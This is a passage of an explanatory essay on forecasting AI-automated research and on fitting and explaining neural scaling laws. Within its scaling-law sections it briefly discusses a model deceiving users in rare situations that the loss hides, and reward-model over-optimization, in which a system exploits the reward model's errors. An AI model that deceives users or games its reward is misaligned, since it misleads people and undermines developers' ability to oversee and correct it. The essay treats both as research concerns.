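They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up programming. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so they assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially. The forecast needs today's uplift, the doubling time of uplift minus one, and the uplift at which an Automated Coder has arrived. Kokotajlo's values were 2, five months and 20. Going from 2 to 20 multiplies uplift minus one by 19, which takes

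5 × log₂(19/1) = 21 months

and gives a date of May 2028.

The current uplift is very uncertain. A METR study of programmers found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated an average uplift of 4 in an April survey. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value. Starting from 1.04, reaching 20 takes 5 × log₂(19/0.04) = 44 months, and the Automated Coder arrives in spring 2030.

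The doubling time comes partly from the same surveys. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 1.25 seven months before they reported 4, so uplift minus one grew 12-fold and doubled about every two months. If employees always exaggerate uplift minus one by the same factor, the exaggeration doesn't affect the doubling time. The team lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the latest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was above the long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. With 3.5 months, the date would be November 2027.

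The forecast depends much less on the required uplift than on the required time horizon. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the value in the full AI Futures Model, adds only three or four months to the forecast. Raising the required time horizon from one month to 100 years adds about ten doublings, or more than three years at four months each. This is the best argument for using uplift, because the endpoint is still a guess but a wrong guess changes the forecast less.

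Although the extrapolation looks like a pure curve, it also follows from Kwa's equations. If AI does a share f of the work in almost no time, uplift is 1/(1 − f), and therefore

uplift − 1 = f / (1 − f) = (CS/E)^v.

If effective compute grows exponentially, so does uplift minus one. With 13-fold annual growth in effective compute, uplift minus one doubles every 9.7 months if 1/v = 3 and every 4.9 months if 1/v = 1.5. Kokotajlo's five months is therefore close to the shortest doubling time in Kwa's range, and the 3.5 months from the adjusted surveys is below that range. Some of the difference may arise because Kwa's share covers all AI research, and AI will probably automate coding before the rest.

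The different endpoints also matter, because an uplift of 20 corresponds to automating 95% of tasks, and Kwa's simplified case reaches that level in late 2029, two years before it reaches 99%. As long as effective compute grows steadily, the eight-parameter mechanism doesn't change the shape of the line. It becomes useful when growth speeds up or slows down, because it predicts which way the line bends and by how much.

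### Do three agreeing methods count as three?

Lifland and colleagues kept the large model instead of replacing it with the small one. They used uplift as a new way to set the capability level at which the AI Futures Model reaches the Automated Coder, and added another method based on revenue. The leading AI company's annualized revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index. The team guessed how much revenue a company would have when it got its first Automated Coder, and extended this relation to that point. Each author then chose weights for the three methods, with uplift getting the most.

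With Kokotajlo's parameters, the methods based on time horizon, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date. Kokotajlo had guessed the parameters before seeing the results and took the agreement as some reason for more confidence.

The three methods draw on benchmark scores, employee surveys and company accounts. These sources have different flaws, and an error in one needn't appear in the others. But all three methods use the same loop and the same schedule for hardware and staff. Each also needs an endpoint that nobody has observed, and one person with one overall view of AI progress supplied all three endpoints. The team admits that existing views may have unconsciously influenced the estimates, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before choosing uplift parameters.

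How much the agreement is worth depends on the correlation between the errors. Three equally uncertain estimates whose errors have a correlation of ρ contain as much information as

3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent ones. That makes 1.5 estimates if ρ is 0.5, and about 1.2 if ρ is 0.8. Nobody has measured ρ here, but the differences between forecasters suggest that it is high. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030, though they used the same model and the same data. If changing the forecaster moves the date by two years and changing the method hardly moves it, the forecaster's judgement is probably producing much of the agreement. A stronger test would have a different person set the parameters for each method, without knowing what the others had chosen.

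### Which assumption drives the date?

The argument for many named parameters is that people can debate them one at a time. In the April update, Kokotajlo reduced the horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. He and Lifland also shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. A reader who was less impressed by Opus 4.6 can enter three years on the project's website and see how the forecast changes.

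This works less well when parameters interact. In the earlier table, raising the required horizon from one year to 128 adds about a month if d is 0.8, but nine years if d is 1.1. Someone who tested the required horizon only at d = 0.8 would conclude that it was unimportant. Trying every combination of a high and a low value takes 256 runs with eight parameters, but 8.6 billion with 33. Modellers usually draw parameters at random instead, which estimates the overall spread well, but the spread alone doesn't show which assumption produced it.

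Forecasters can also disagree about things that a model's parameters don't capture. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland compared his views of the Automated Coder with Kokotajlo's and thought that, outside the model's parameters, the biggest difference was intuition. Kokotajlo felt that extending the progress of coding agents led to an Automated Coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland felt it would take longer. In December Lifland had also moved the model's median about a year and a half later to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data.

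The three models compare as follows:

| | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model | Uplift extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 33 | 8 | 3 |
| Event | Automated Coder, then superintelligence | AI can do 99% of AI research tasks | Automated Coder |
| Median or central date | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | 2032 | May 2028 (Kokotajlo's values) |
| Causes it includes | Coding, research taste, experiments, hardware, staff | Automation, hardware, staff | None |

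Anyone can check the uplift extrapolation with a calculator, but it is less simple than it looks because its doubling time combines growth in hardware, growth in software and the spread of automation in one number. Two people could agree on a doubling time of five months while one expected rapid growth in hardware and the other rapid automation. They would discover their disagreement only when one of these changed. A government also couldn't use the extrapolation to estimate how a limit on computing power would affect the date. The August version of the AI Futures Model simulates the leading company's training run, partly to estimate the effects of such limits.

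### The acceleration the model missed

METR's November report on Anthropic gave these models an early test. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from it that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model, which used Kokotajlo's parameters, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. The model contained the right kind of feedback, but the feedback was much too weak or came too late.

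Kwa's model would probably have missed it too. In the model, automation multiplies the speed of software research by (1/(1 − f))^α. Even with α at 0.35, the top of Kwa's range, a speed-up of 1.7 requires AI to do 78% of research tasks. The simplified case with 1/v = 3 gives 58% for November. Automation reaches 78% by then only near the fast end of the ranges. For example, with half the tasks automated in January and 1/v = 1.5, it reaches 81%.

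People who relied on judgement were no closer. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

The measurement could also be wrong. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration by a factor of anywhere from 1.3 to 3, including the part not due to AI. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell by how much. Naam argues that forecasts like *AI 2027* greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can do.

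Lifland and colleagues responded with several simple extrapolations and a filtered version of the large model. The extrapolations put the Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The filtered version kept only simulations in which AI had sped up progress by about 1.7 times by November 2026, and its median was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the median moved later, because progress then had to accelerate less sharply.

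Filtering makes sense if the equations are right and only the parameter values were wrong. If the equations are wrong, the surviving simulations may match November's figure only because unusual parameter values cancel the error, and we have little reason to trust their later predictions. The simple extrapolations avoid this problem, but most of them assume that AI won't speed up research any further.

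The November update reports that all its contributors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Lifland's median had been about 2030. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of this happening in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

The new date is close to the one in *AI 2027*, but this doesn't vindicate the original model, whose date was partly the result of a bug that overstated how much AI would speed up research in the years before the superhuman coder. The team has looked for the fault in the AI Futures Model's parameters and equations but has reached no firm conclusion. One measured speed-up is too little evidence to show which of the 33 parameters was wrong.

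## Can curves fitted to small training runs predict large ones?

Forecasters of automated AI research have only one history to learn from, but a developer planning a large training run can do hundreds of small ones first. The developer can choose the size of each model and the amount of text it is trained on, then fit a curve, called a scaling law, to the results. Developers rely heavily on this curve because they can usually afford to train their largest model only once.

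### A formula for planning a training run

Most scaling laws for language models predict the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The loss is the average, over many tokens, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. The standard law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where D is the number of tokens the model reads in training and N is the number of weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. AI researchers usually call the weights parameters, but they are separate from the law's own five parameters, E, A, B, α and β.

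E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the loss added by having a limited network and limited data. There are theoretical reasons for dividing the loss this way, but the values of the exponents come from fitting the curve to the results of training runs.

To fit the law, a computer adjusts the five parameters until the predicted losses are as close as possible to the measured ones. The usual measure of error gives large misses less weight than squaring would, so a few odd runs can't dominate the fit. The search can settle on a poor set of parameters that no small adjustment improves, so researchers start it from many points, often thousands, and keep the best result.

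Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, fitted the law to 240 training runs from an earlier study and got

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366.

For a model with 70 billion weights that reads 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term is 0.082 and the data term is 0.075, so the predicted loss is 1.974.

Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. With a fixed amount of compute C, a larger model must therefore read fewer tokens. The lowest loss for a given C comes from a model of size

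N = G × (C/6)^a, with a = β/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β)).

With the values above, a is 0.51 and G is 0.12. DeepMind trained its Gopher model with 5.76 × 10²³ operations. For that budget the formula gives 72 billion weights and 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 18 tokens per weight. Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

### Why the first law gave different advice

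Gopher's design followed the advice in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020). They found that loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. By their analysis, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73, so a developer with 100 times more compute should use about 29 times more weights but only 3.5 times more tokens. Several developers then built ever larger models and kept the training data at around 300 billion tokens.

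Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that the best model size grows with compute raised to a power of about 0.5, so 100 times more compute calls for 10 times more weights and 10 times more tokens. They estimated this exponent in three ways. The first followed models of fixed sizes through training and noted which had the lowest loss at each amount of compute, which gave 0.50. The second trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets. The loss at each budget was lowest at an intermediate size, because the smallest models were limited by their size and the largest by their data, and this best size grew with an exponent of 0.49. The third fitted the five-parameter formula and gave 0.46.

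They then tested the result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, on about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks, including a score of 67.5% on the exam-style test MMLU, more than 7 points above Gopher. This was a demanding out-of-sample test, since the largest of the nine budgets was nearly 200 times smaller. It showed that Gopher was too large for its data, but it could not determine the exponent precisely, because the loss changes little near the best size:

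| Plan for Gopher's compute | Weights | Tokens | Loss by the refitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher as trained | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 2.000 |
| Hoffmann's third method | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 1.978 |
| Refitted formula | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 1.974 |
| Chinchilla as trained | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 |

The same formula predicts that a well-planned run could have matched Gopher with about half its compute. Choosing 40 billion weights instead of 72 billion wastes only about 11% of the compute.

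Hoffmann and colleagues attributed much of the difference from Kaplan's exponent to the learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each step. Developers lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for all models and took loss measurements partway through. A model partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends at that point, so short runs looked worse than they should have. At small budgets, this made small models with longer training look best. The effect faded at larger budgets, so the best model size seemed to grow faster with budget than it did.

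*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduced both laws by varying several choices, including how to count weights. Kaplan's team had left out the embedding weights, which turn each token into a list of numbers. These make up most of a very small model but little of a large one. Leaving them out lowers the count for a model with 5.2 million weights by 93.5%, to 0.33 million, but for one with 902 million weights by only 8.4%. The larger model then appears to be about 2,500 times the size of the smaller one, when it is actually 174 times the size.

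Suppose the true exponent is 0.5, so that the best number of tokens also grows 174-fold over this range. An analyst who uses the incomplete count for both size and compute will get

log 2500 / (log 2500 + log 174) = 0.60.

A bookkeeping choice can therefore produce nearly half of the gap between 0.5 and 0.73. The choice matters most for small models, the ones researchers can afford to train in large numbers.

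### A search that stopped early

The third of Hoffmann's three exponents is close to the other two but implies a noticeably different training plan. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that it calls for about 70 tokens per weight, compared with the 20 used for Chinchilla. They did not have the original data to refit the formula, so they reconstructed the data from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its point.

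They found two faults. The published data exponent was rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large for 100 billion tokens. Hoffmann's team had also averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, so the search stopped before it reached the best fit. The team confirmed this.

The early stop also made the estimate look more precise than it was. To measure the uncertainty, the team had refitted the law to many random samples of the runs. Each refit stopped close to where it started, so they all gave nearly the same answer, and the reported 80% interval for the exponent ran from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. Their own interval was about 50 times wider, and their estimate of 0.51 agreed with the results of the first two methods.

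The correction also raised the loss floor from 1.69 to 1.82. Unlimited model size and data could still reduce the loss of a model like Chinchilla by about 0.23 according to the original fit, but by only about 0.16 according to the refit.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original Chinchilla analysis in various ways and found that its planning advice, a ratio of 20 tokens per weight, held up. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this ratio minimizes the training loss for a fixed training budget. But a developer that expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained for longer, because it costs less to run.

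### Missing details and fragile fits

Besiroglu's team could find the error because the chart contained enough data to repeat the analysis. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that most would be hard to check:

| What the paper provides | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A scaling law with numbers | 45 |
| Definitions of the variables | 36 |
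| A description of the curve fitting | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or saved models | 17 |

Most papers that gave the number of data points used fewer than 50, and only 13 of the 51 papers trained a model with more than two billion weights. Most of the 51 did not meaningfully validate their law.

Li and colleagues then fitted laws to three sets of training runs, one of them their own, changing one decision at a time. Using one learning rate for every model instead of tuning it changed the results dramatically, as did leaving out the larger models. The best ratio for large budgets came out below 18 tokens per weight when they kept only runs with at most 18, and above 22 when they kept only runs with at least 22. A researcher who has tested only a narrow range of ratios may therefore get an answer that reflects the choice of runs.

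The starting point of the search also affected the result. On the reconstructed Chinchilla data, a search that began from Hoffmann's published values ended close to them, even though a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit. Li and colleagues propose a checklist of details to report, but say that no procedure guarantees a good fit.

These results are consistent with the robustness of Chinchilla's ratio, which comes from a large set of runs with carefully matched schedules and can hold under many changes to the analysis. A new law fitted to 30 runs on different data lacks that support.

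### Many parameter sets, nearly the same fit

Even a perfect search for the best-fitting parameters might not settle the forecast, because other parameters might fit the small runs about equally well but give different predictions for large ones. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for such parameters in *Ambiguous Fits*. They call this problem the Rashomon effect, a term from Breiman, who had seen it in his neural networks.

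The study fitted the standard law to each of four real collections of between 81 and 149 training runs, including those behind Chinchilla and Meta's Llama 3. Each fit was done in the usual way, searching from 3,125 starting points. The study then searched for other parameters that fitted at least as well and compared the predictions at 300 times the largest compute in the data. The predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst.

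The factors are so large partly because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Cutting the part of the loss above the floor by 10% takes 1.8 times as much compute, according to Besiroglu's formula. For a model like Chinchilla, that 10% is less than 1% of the total loss. A small error in the predicted loss therefore leads to a large error in the predicted compute needed to reach a given loss.

Some of the spread came from imperfect searches for the best fit. The usual method's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the lowest possible, so many other fits could match the data at least as well. But a better search doesn't always settle which fit is right. Using ten artificial data points, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits whose errors differed by less than 0.12%, but whose estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed 75-fold.

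They propose reporting the whole range of predictions from near-best fits. Their method divides the space of possible parameter values into boxes. They rewrite the law so that raising any parameter can only raise the predicted loss for the runs in the data. The predictions at a box's lowest and highest corners then bound every prediction inside it. If even the most favourable combination of predictions within those bounds fits worse than a solution already found, the computer discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats the test. This process can guarantee that no fit beats the best one found by more than a chosen margin, and it can calculate the highest and lowest predictions among the near-best fits. For a law with three parameters, calculating each of these limits took under a minute. For the standard law, which has five, the calculation required too much computation at the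 precision needed, so the factors of 14 to 146 come from an ordinary search and the true ranges could be wider.

A guaranteed range of this kind can still miss the true value, because it covers uncertainty about the formula's parameters but not about the formula itself. Mlodozeniec and Frei generated their artificial data from a curve that becomes less steep partway along and has no floor. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, every near-best fit put the loss between 0.12 and 0.24, but the generating curve gives 0.045. The fitted formula had matched the change in slope by including a floor that the generating curve doesn't have.

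The usual fit may still predict large runs well even when the data allow many curves. One of the four collections, Delphi, includes seven held-out runs with up to 10²³ operations, about 275 times the largest budget used for fitting. The report on Delphi is titled "Scaling laws that extrapolate 300x past the fit". But a researcher can't know before the large run whether the curve they picked is a good one.

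### More flexible curves

If the formula is the problem, a richer one might help. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed one that allows breaks, where the slope changes smoothly from one value to another. It can also include the learning rate, repeated use of the same data and other factors that may help up to a point and then hurt. They fitted it to some of the runs in each data set and scored it on others outside that range. It had the lowest error on 14 of 23 image-classification tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. The typical errors on some of the language tasks were:

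| Quantity predicted | Standard law | Unified law |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, Hoffmann's runs | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Error rate at predicting a passage's last word, Hoffmann's runs | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Loss, models with a constant learning rate | 7.2% | 0.8% |
| Error rate on common-sense questions, same models | 4.5% | 1.3% |

The standard law already predicted the loss of Hoffmann's models well, since their training schedules matched their data. The unified law helped most with models trained differently. Its flexibility didn't make it overfit in these tests, partly because Caballero and colleagues chose the number of breaks by checking predictions on runs they had temporarily set aside.

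Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, used a small neural network instead of a formula. They trained it on the histories of 144 training runs, with models of 90 million to one billion weights and scores on 66 tasks. The network takes a new model's scores from the first 20% of its training, along with the probabilities that the model gives to individual tokens, and predicts the model's scores for the rest of the run.

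The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, 44% below the 3.56 points of the usual method, which uses a logistic curve to convert average loss into a score on each task. The logistic curves had an advantage, because Hu and colleagues gave them the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict. The curves' error was about four times as high on unfamiliar families of models as on new runs of familiar ones. The network remained more accurate on the unfamiliar families, including on a model with 12 billion weights.

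About 90% of the improvement came from replacing the logistic curve, which applies only a general rule, with a network that uses the model's earlier scores. The network can help a developer decide whether to continue a run, and it picked the better of two runs 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the logistic curves. But because it needs those scores, it can't predict a large model's performance before training begins. It is also much harder to inspect than a curve with five parameters.

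### From loss to abilities and misbehaviour

A developer worried about safety needs to predict particular abilities and behaviours, and a good forecast of loss may not help much with this. Performance improves steadily on some tasks as models grow and levels off on others. Hu and colleagues note that larger models do worse on still others.

The scoring method can make the problem look worse. Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, and the chance of getting each one right rises from 80% to 90% to 95%. If the chances are independent, success on the whole task rises from 11% to 35% to 60%. An evaluator who records only complete successes sees a sudden new ability, although scoring each token would show gradual progress. Li and colleagues cite research in which changing the measure in this way turned apparent jumps into smooth curves. For a dangerous task, however, complete success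 may be what matters.

Rare behaviour hardly affects the loss. If a model starts to deceive users in situations that account for one token in 100,000, and its loss on those tokens changes by 5, its average loss changes by 0.00005. Besiroglu and colleagues could read the losses in Hoffmann's chart only to within about 0.01, and their estimate of the floor has a standard error of 0.03. Two models could therefore have practically the same loss and differ completely in this behaviour.

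Fitting a curve to the behaviour itself requires examples of it in small models. Caballero and colleagues studied this limit with a task in which a network must learn which 4 of 40 binary digits determine the answer. The network makes no visible progress for the first few hundred steps and then learns. Their law could predict this change only if some of the data were close enough to it. This was true even in a simulation without noise, which represents averaging over unlimited runs. Repeating experiments far below the scale at which a misbehaviour begins therefore won't reveal what that scale is.

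One safety problem for which researchers have fitted a law is over-optimization of a reward model. A reward model is trained to predict how people would rate an AI system's answers, and developers use its scores as the goal in further training. Past some point the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, because the system exploits the reward model's errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this with a separate reward model standing in for human judgement. When a system generates many answers and picks the one with the highest score, their law for the true reward is

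R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the original system's. For reinforcement learning, the law is R = d(α − β log d).

With selection, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), so a developer who knew both parameters would know when to stop. Early data determine α much better than β. If α is 1, the peak is at d = 2 when β is 0.25 and at d = 2.5 when β is 0.2. At d = 0.5, the true rewards for these two values of β are 0.44 and 0.45, a difference that noise could easily hide. At d = 3, they are 0.75 and 1.2.

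Another fault of the law for reinforcement learning is that its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero, so it can't be right at the very start of training. In their survey, Li and colleagues count the paper among those that validated their law, but not among those that reported how they fitted it.

Caballero and colleagues also extrapolated reinforcement learning results with their unified law, but those results measure how well systems perform, not whether they exploit errors in the reward. To locate the peak in the true reward, a developer has to optimize some systems past it and have a trustworthy judge score the answers. This is practical with small systems. For a large one, the developer must also assume that α and β keep changing with size as they did before, and that the judge can still recognize a bad answer.

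## What does a theory of training add to a fitted curve?

Developers who extrapolate a scaling law assume that its exponents will stay the same in larger models, but the fit doesn't explain why they should. If researchers knew what produces the exponents, they might also know what would change them.

Developers choose the network, the data and the rule that adjusts the weights at each step, and they can record every number during training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the obstacle to a theory is complexity, because billions of weights affect one another. In a sense, a training run is a perfect mechanistic model of itself, but it is useless for prediction because getting the answer means doing the whole run. A theory has to predict the result correctly while leaving out almost all of the detail.

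### The case for a theory

Simon and colleagues expect such a theory to emerge and call it "learning mechanics", after the branches of physics that study motion. They offer five kinds of evidence. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, and these learn the strongest patterns in their data first. Networks become easier to describe in the limit of infinite width, as a gas does with infinitely many particles. Some aggregate quantities, such as the loss, follow simple laws. Theorists have worked out how some training settings interact. Finally, networks of different designs often develop similar internal representations, which suggests a common cause.

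One of the simple laws concerns sharpness, which is how strongly the loss curves in the direction where it curves most. When a network trains on all its data at every step, with a learning rate of η, the sharpness typically climbs to about 2/η and stays there. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature s, the loss is ½sw², where w is the distance from the bottom, and one training step changes w to (1 − ηs)w. If η is 0.01, the limit is 200. At a curvature of 190, each step multiplies w by −0.9 and the network settles. At 210, each step multiplies it by −1.1 and the network overshoots further every time. In real networks the valley isn't an exact parabola, and the overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down. There is still no explanation for why the sharpness climbs in realistic networks.

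Theory has been most useful to developers in setting the learning rate. The best learning rate normally falls as a network gets wider, so a value tuned on a small network is too high for a large one. Theorists studied infinitely wide networks and worked out how to scale the initial weights and learning rates so that the best setting hardly changes with width. A developer can then tune the learning rate on a small network and use it for a large one. This is a prediction about a network nobody has trained yet, although the theory doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths.

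Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm, which were found in data and explained later. The comparison is encouraging but selective, because the famous regularities are mostly the ones that turned out to have an explanation. The Titius–Bode rule for the spacing of the planets predicted Uranus's distance from the sun to within about 2% before the planet was discovered, but it put Neptune almost 30% too far out. A theory also shows where a law stops working. The theory of gases, for example, explains both Boyle's law and its failure in dense gases.

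Simon and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that decades of work have produced no theory. They reply that deep learning's success is recent, that experiments are now quick, and that other sciences took decades too. They agree that a full theory of large language models is a long way off, but say that partial theories, like the one for learning rates, are already useful. Another objection is that a theory of weights is too low-level to explain a model's behaviour. They answer that AI needs a physics, a biology and a psychology, and that their theory is the physics. They think AI is unlikely to work out the theory suddenly and on its own. Even if it did, they argue, people would need a theory they could understand in order to oversee AI systems.

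### Deriving a power law

A common explanation of scaling laws starts from the data. Suppose a task consists of many separate patterns, numbered from most common to rarest, and pattern i occurs with frequency proportional to i^(−a), where a is greater than 1.

Each time a pattern occurs, training removes a small fixed share of the remaining error on it. With suitable units of time, the error on pattern i after training for a time t is therefore

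e^(−t × i^(−a)).

The error is close to zero for patterns with t × i^(−a) well above 1, and has hardly changed for patterns with t × i^(−a) well below 1. The boundary between learned and unlearned patterns is where this product equals 1, which is at

i = t^(1/a).

The remaining loss comes from the patterns beyond the boundary, each weighted by its frequency. Adding them up gives approximately

∫ i^(−a) di from t^(1/a) to infinity = t^(−(1 − 1/a)) / (a − 1).

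The loss therefore falls as a power of training time, with an exponent of 1 − 1/a. If a is 2, the network has learned the 10 most common patterns by t = 100, and the rest contribute a loss of about 0.095. By t = 10,000 it has learned 100 patterns, and the loss is about 0.01. Training 100 times as long cuts the loss about tenfold, which matches an exponent of ½.

A modeller could choose a to match a real scaling law. When a language model sees each piece of text once, training time is roughly proportional to the amount of data. Besiroglu's team found a data exponent of 0.366, which the formula reproduces when a is 1.58. Choosing a this way only calibrates the theory. Testing it would require measuring a in the text beforehand, and it isn't clear which patterns to count. Counting single words wouldn't work, because their frequencies fall roughly as 1/i, which corresponds to a = 1, and the formula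 then gives an exponent of zero.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, tested a version of this derivation in a toy model where they controlled the frequencies. A small network had to learn the correct multiplier for each of 1,024 features. The multipliers fell as i^(−b), so rare features also mattered less, which changes the predicted exponent to (a + 2b − 1)/a. The measured exponents matched the formula across a range of values for a and b. This shows that the derivation's approximations are good, but the toy model was built to satisfy the theory's assumptions.

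Chen and colleagues then dropped the assumption that features don't overlap. A language model has to represent tens of thousands of tokens and perhaps millions of concepts in only a few thousand dimensions, so its features do overlap, which is called superposition. When the researchers represented the 1,024 features in fewer dimensions, the exponent in the middle of training became about 1, whatever the values of a and b. Without overlap, the formula gives an exponent of 0.09 when a = 1.1 and b = 0. With that exponent, ten times as much training reduces the loss by 19%, compared with 90% when the exponent is 1.

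Overlap has this effect because it mixes common and rare features, so the network learns them all at once instead of one after another. The advantage is temporary, since a network with too few dimensions eventually stops improving. Chen and colleagues say it is still an open question why the exponent is 1. Their simplified equations explain why the network learns the features at similar rates but don't produce the exponent of 1, so the toy model's law is itself a fitted one that needs an explanation.

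### Many causes, one curve

The loss can follow a power law even when the data don't. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict random walks. Each walk moved among about 8,000 randomly linked points, with an equal chance of going to any neighbouring point at each step. Nothing in these data follows a power law, yet the loss fell as a power of both network size and amount of data. For the amount of data, the squared error of a power-law fit was 24 times smaller than that of an exponential fit.

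They then made the data gradually more like language:

| Training data | Exponent for network size | Exponent for amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk without power laws | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text generated from word-pair frequencies | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer language model | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer language model | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real text | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |

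The explanation based on common and rare patterns could still be right for language, but the random walk shows that a power law in the loss isn't evidence for it. Even the random walk lacks a complete theory. Counting the walker's moves would give an excess loss that falls as 1/D, where D is the amount of data, but the transformer's fell only as 1/D^0.75.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, propose another cause, which is that more data lets a model make use of words further back. The correlation between tokens that are n apart falls as n^(−β), while the sampling noise in a text of P tokens falls as P^(−1/2). The model can use a correlation only if it is stronger than the noise, so the usable context grows as P^(1/(2β)). The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, falls towards its floor as n^(−γ).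 Putting the two together gives a loss above the floor proportional to

P^(−γ/(2β)).

In TinyStories, a collection of simple AI-written stories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88. A hundred times more data therefore makes the usable context about 14 times longer and cuts the loss above the floor by 57%. The predicted exponent is 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for a set of Wikipedia articles, and both agree with the losses of models the team trained.

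This is a stronger test than choosing the value of *a* to fit the curve, because the team didn't adjust any number to match the scaling curve. The team used trained models to estimate γ, since counting every possible context is infeasible, but several types of model gave similar values. The tests cover contexts of only a few tens of tokens, and Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the theory holds for models trained on trillions of tokens.

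In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that the exponents of large language models hardly depend on the data. In their account, the exponent for training time is 1/3 because of softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. As the predictions become more confident, softmax weakens the learning signal, which slows further progress. The loss also has one term inversely proportional to the network's width and another inversely proportional to its depth. The number of weights grows as width² × depth, so if width and depth grow in step, each grows as the cube root of the number of weights, and the exponent for model size is also 1/3.

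Both are close to the 0.348 and 0.366 that Besiroglu's team found. When Liu and Gore let the time exponent vary in fits to four models from the open Pythia family, it came out between 0.31 and 0.37. They present the idea as a hypothesis that needs more verification. The explanations compare as follows:

| Explanation | Exponent for training time or data | Effect of changing the data's statistics |
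|---|---|---|
| Common patterns first | 1 − 1/a | Changes the exponent |
| Longer usable context | γ/(2β) | Changes the exponent |
| Softmax | 1/3 | Changes only the coefficient |

An ordinary scaling curve can't distinguish these explanations, because a power law with an exponent of 1/3 fits both the softmax explanation and the first one with a = 1.5. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues, 2025) gives a direct example from image recognition. Widening a network and giving it more data both reduced the loss with an exponent of about 0.5, but the number of independent directions in which the networks learned generally rose with width and fell with more data.

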